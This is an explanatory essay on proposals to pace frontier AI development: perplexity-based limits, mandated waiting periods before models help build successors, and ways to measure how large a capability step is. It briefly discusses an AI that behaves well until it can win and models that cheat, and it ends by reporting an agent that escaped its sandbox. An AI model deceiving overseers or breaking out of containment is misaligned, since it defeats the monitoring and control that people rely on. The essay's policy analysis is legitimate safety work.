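On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what AI can do comes from training models to predict text, so developers should track how well their models do that. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, and its logarithm is the prediction loss in the scaling laws. A log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a choice between about two equally likely tokens.

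Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear at log-perplexities of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the programs that read models' written reasoning.

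Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence exceeds people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh on a first proposal, but the proposed limits don't yet restrict anyone because they have no numbers.

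The same drop in perplexity can take very different amounts of time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures OpenAI published for its models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take eleven months at the earlier rate and about seven weeks at the later one. Safety researchers who need six months to study each step would have had enough time before the change but not after it. An agreed limit could help by stopping development until they finished.

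Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but describes three drawbacks of perplexity as the basis for a limit. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. His most damaging objection is that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has learned to predict text. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the scores he cites from a general index of ability:

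| OpenAI model | Ability score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | Almost the same as o1 |
| o1 | 142.5 | Almost the same as GPT-4o |
| GPT-4.5 | 137 | Lower than o3 |
| o3 | 149 | Higher than GPT-4.5 |

Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on how low it could go would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also argues that developers could stay within the limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing their training in ways that worsen a model's perplexity without making it weaker. A limit on prediction alone would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also warns that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

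Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among downloadable reasoning models of equal perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as at the front of the field, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the most advanced private models follow the same pattern, a cap would at best halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that they may not, especially once companies put all their effort into the methods the cap still allows.

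Differences in how models divide text into tokens would also make comparisons between companies unfair. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their log-perplexities (loss per token) are 1.0 and 0.71. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this. The other objections are harder to fix, so perplexity could serve as one warning sign but should not be the only limit.

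### Limits measured in time

Amodei's essay, published on the same day as the OpenAI statement, outlines legislation with a different kind of limit, meant to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement or understanding. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Someone would have to decide which models count as significantly more capable, but the rule doesn't require a universal scale of intelligence.

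Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling that delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated what these waits would achieve, assuming they apply throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives their median estimates.

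| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

They estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue during the delay. They suspect this estimate is slightly too low. Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take years and an agreement with China. He would also rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block models that reach certain thresholds, because people will always dispute whether a model is safe enough. Computing power is easy to count, although better algorithms get more out of the same amount.

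A waiting period is useful only if developers can learn something during it. Two months is enough time to find a model that often cheats, but researchers could wait indefinitely without exposing an AI that behaves well until it can win, unless they could detect its intentions some other way. The milestone in Pachocki's proposal addresses this problem better than a fixed wait, because the next step depends on what researchers can detect.

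### What counts as a small step

AI abilities grow unevenly, which makes any single measure of distance unreliable. A score that averages twenty abilities rises by two points if every ability improves by two, but also if one improves by forty while the rest stay the same. If that one ability is breaking into computers, the second change is a large step. Developers could instead limit the largest gain in any dangerous ability, but this works only for abilities they measure. Pachocki acknowledges that developers may not be testing for the next important ones.

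Abilities also depend on one another. An AI that can break into computers, earn money and deceive people, but loses track of its plans after a day, probably cannot take over anything. Fixing that weakness would change only one test score, but it might make every other ability usable for the first time. Developers could look for such cases by giving a model complete dangerous tasks in a closed environment and recording which parts it fails. A model that fails ten parts is further from being dangerous than one that fails one, even if their average scores are similar. This test would be a crude substitute for Fermi's neutron counter, and it would miss routes to the same result that the testers had not thought of, much as the Castle Bravo designers missed a route to tritium.

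Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee them, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures describe how a company uses AI rather than how intelligent the AI is. Use is much easier to increase in small steps than ability. A company can let a system work for an hour before letting it work for a day, or let it read files before letting it change them, and can withdraw each permission if something goes wrong.

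Such steps are small only if the system cannot give itself more access than its developers intended. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.
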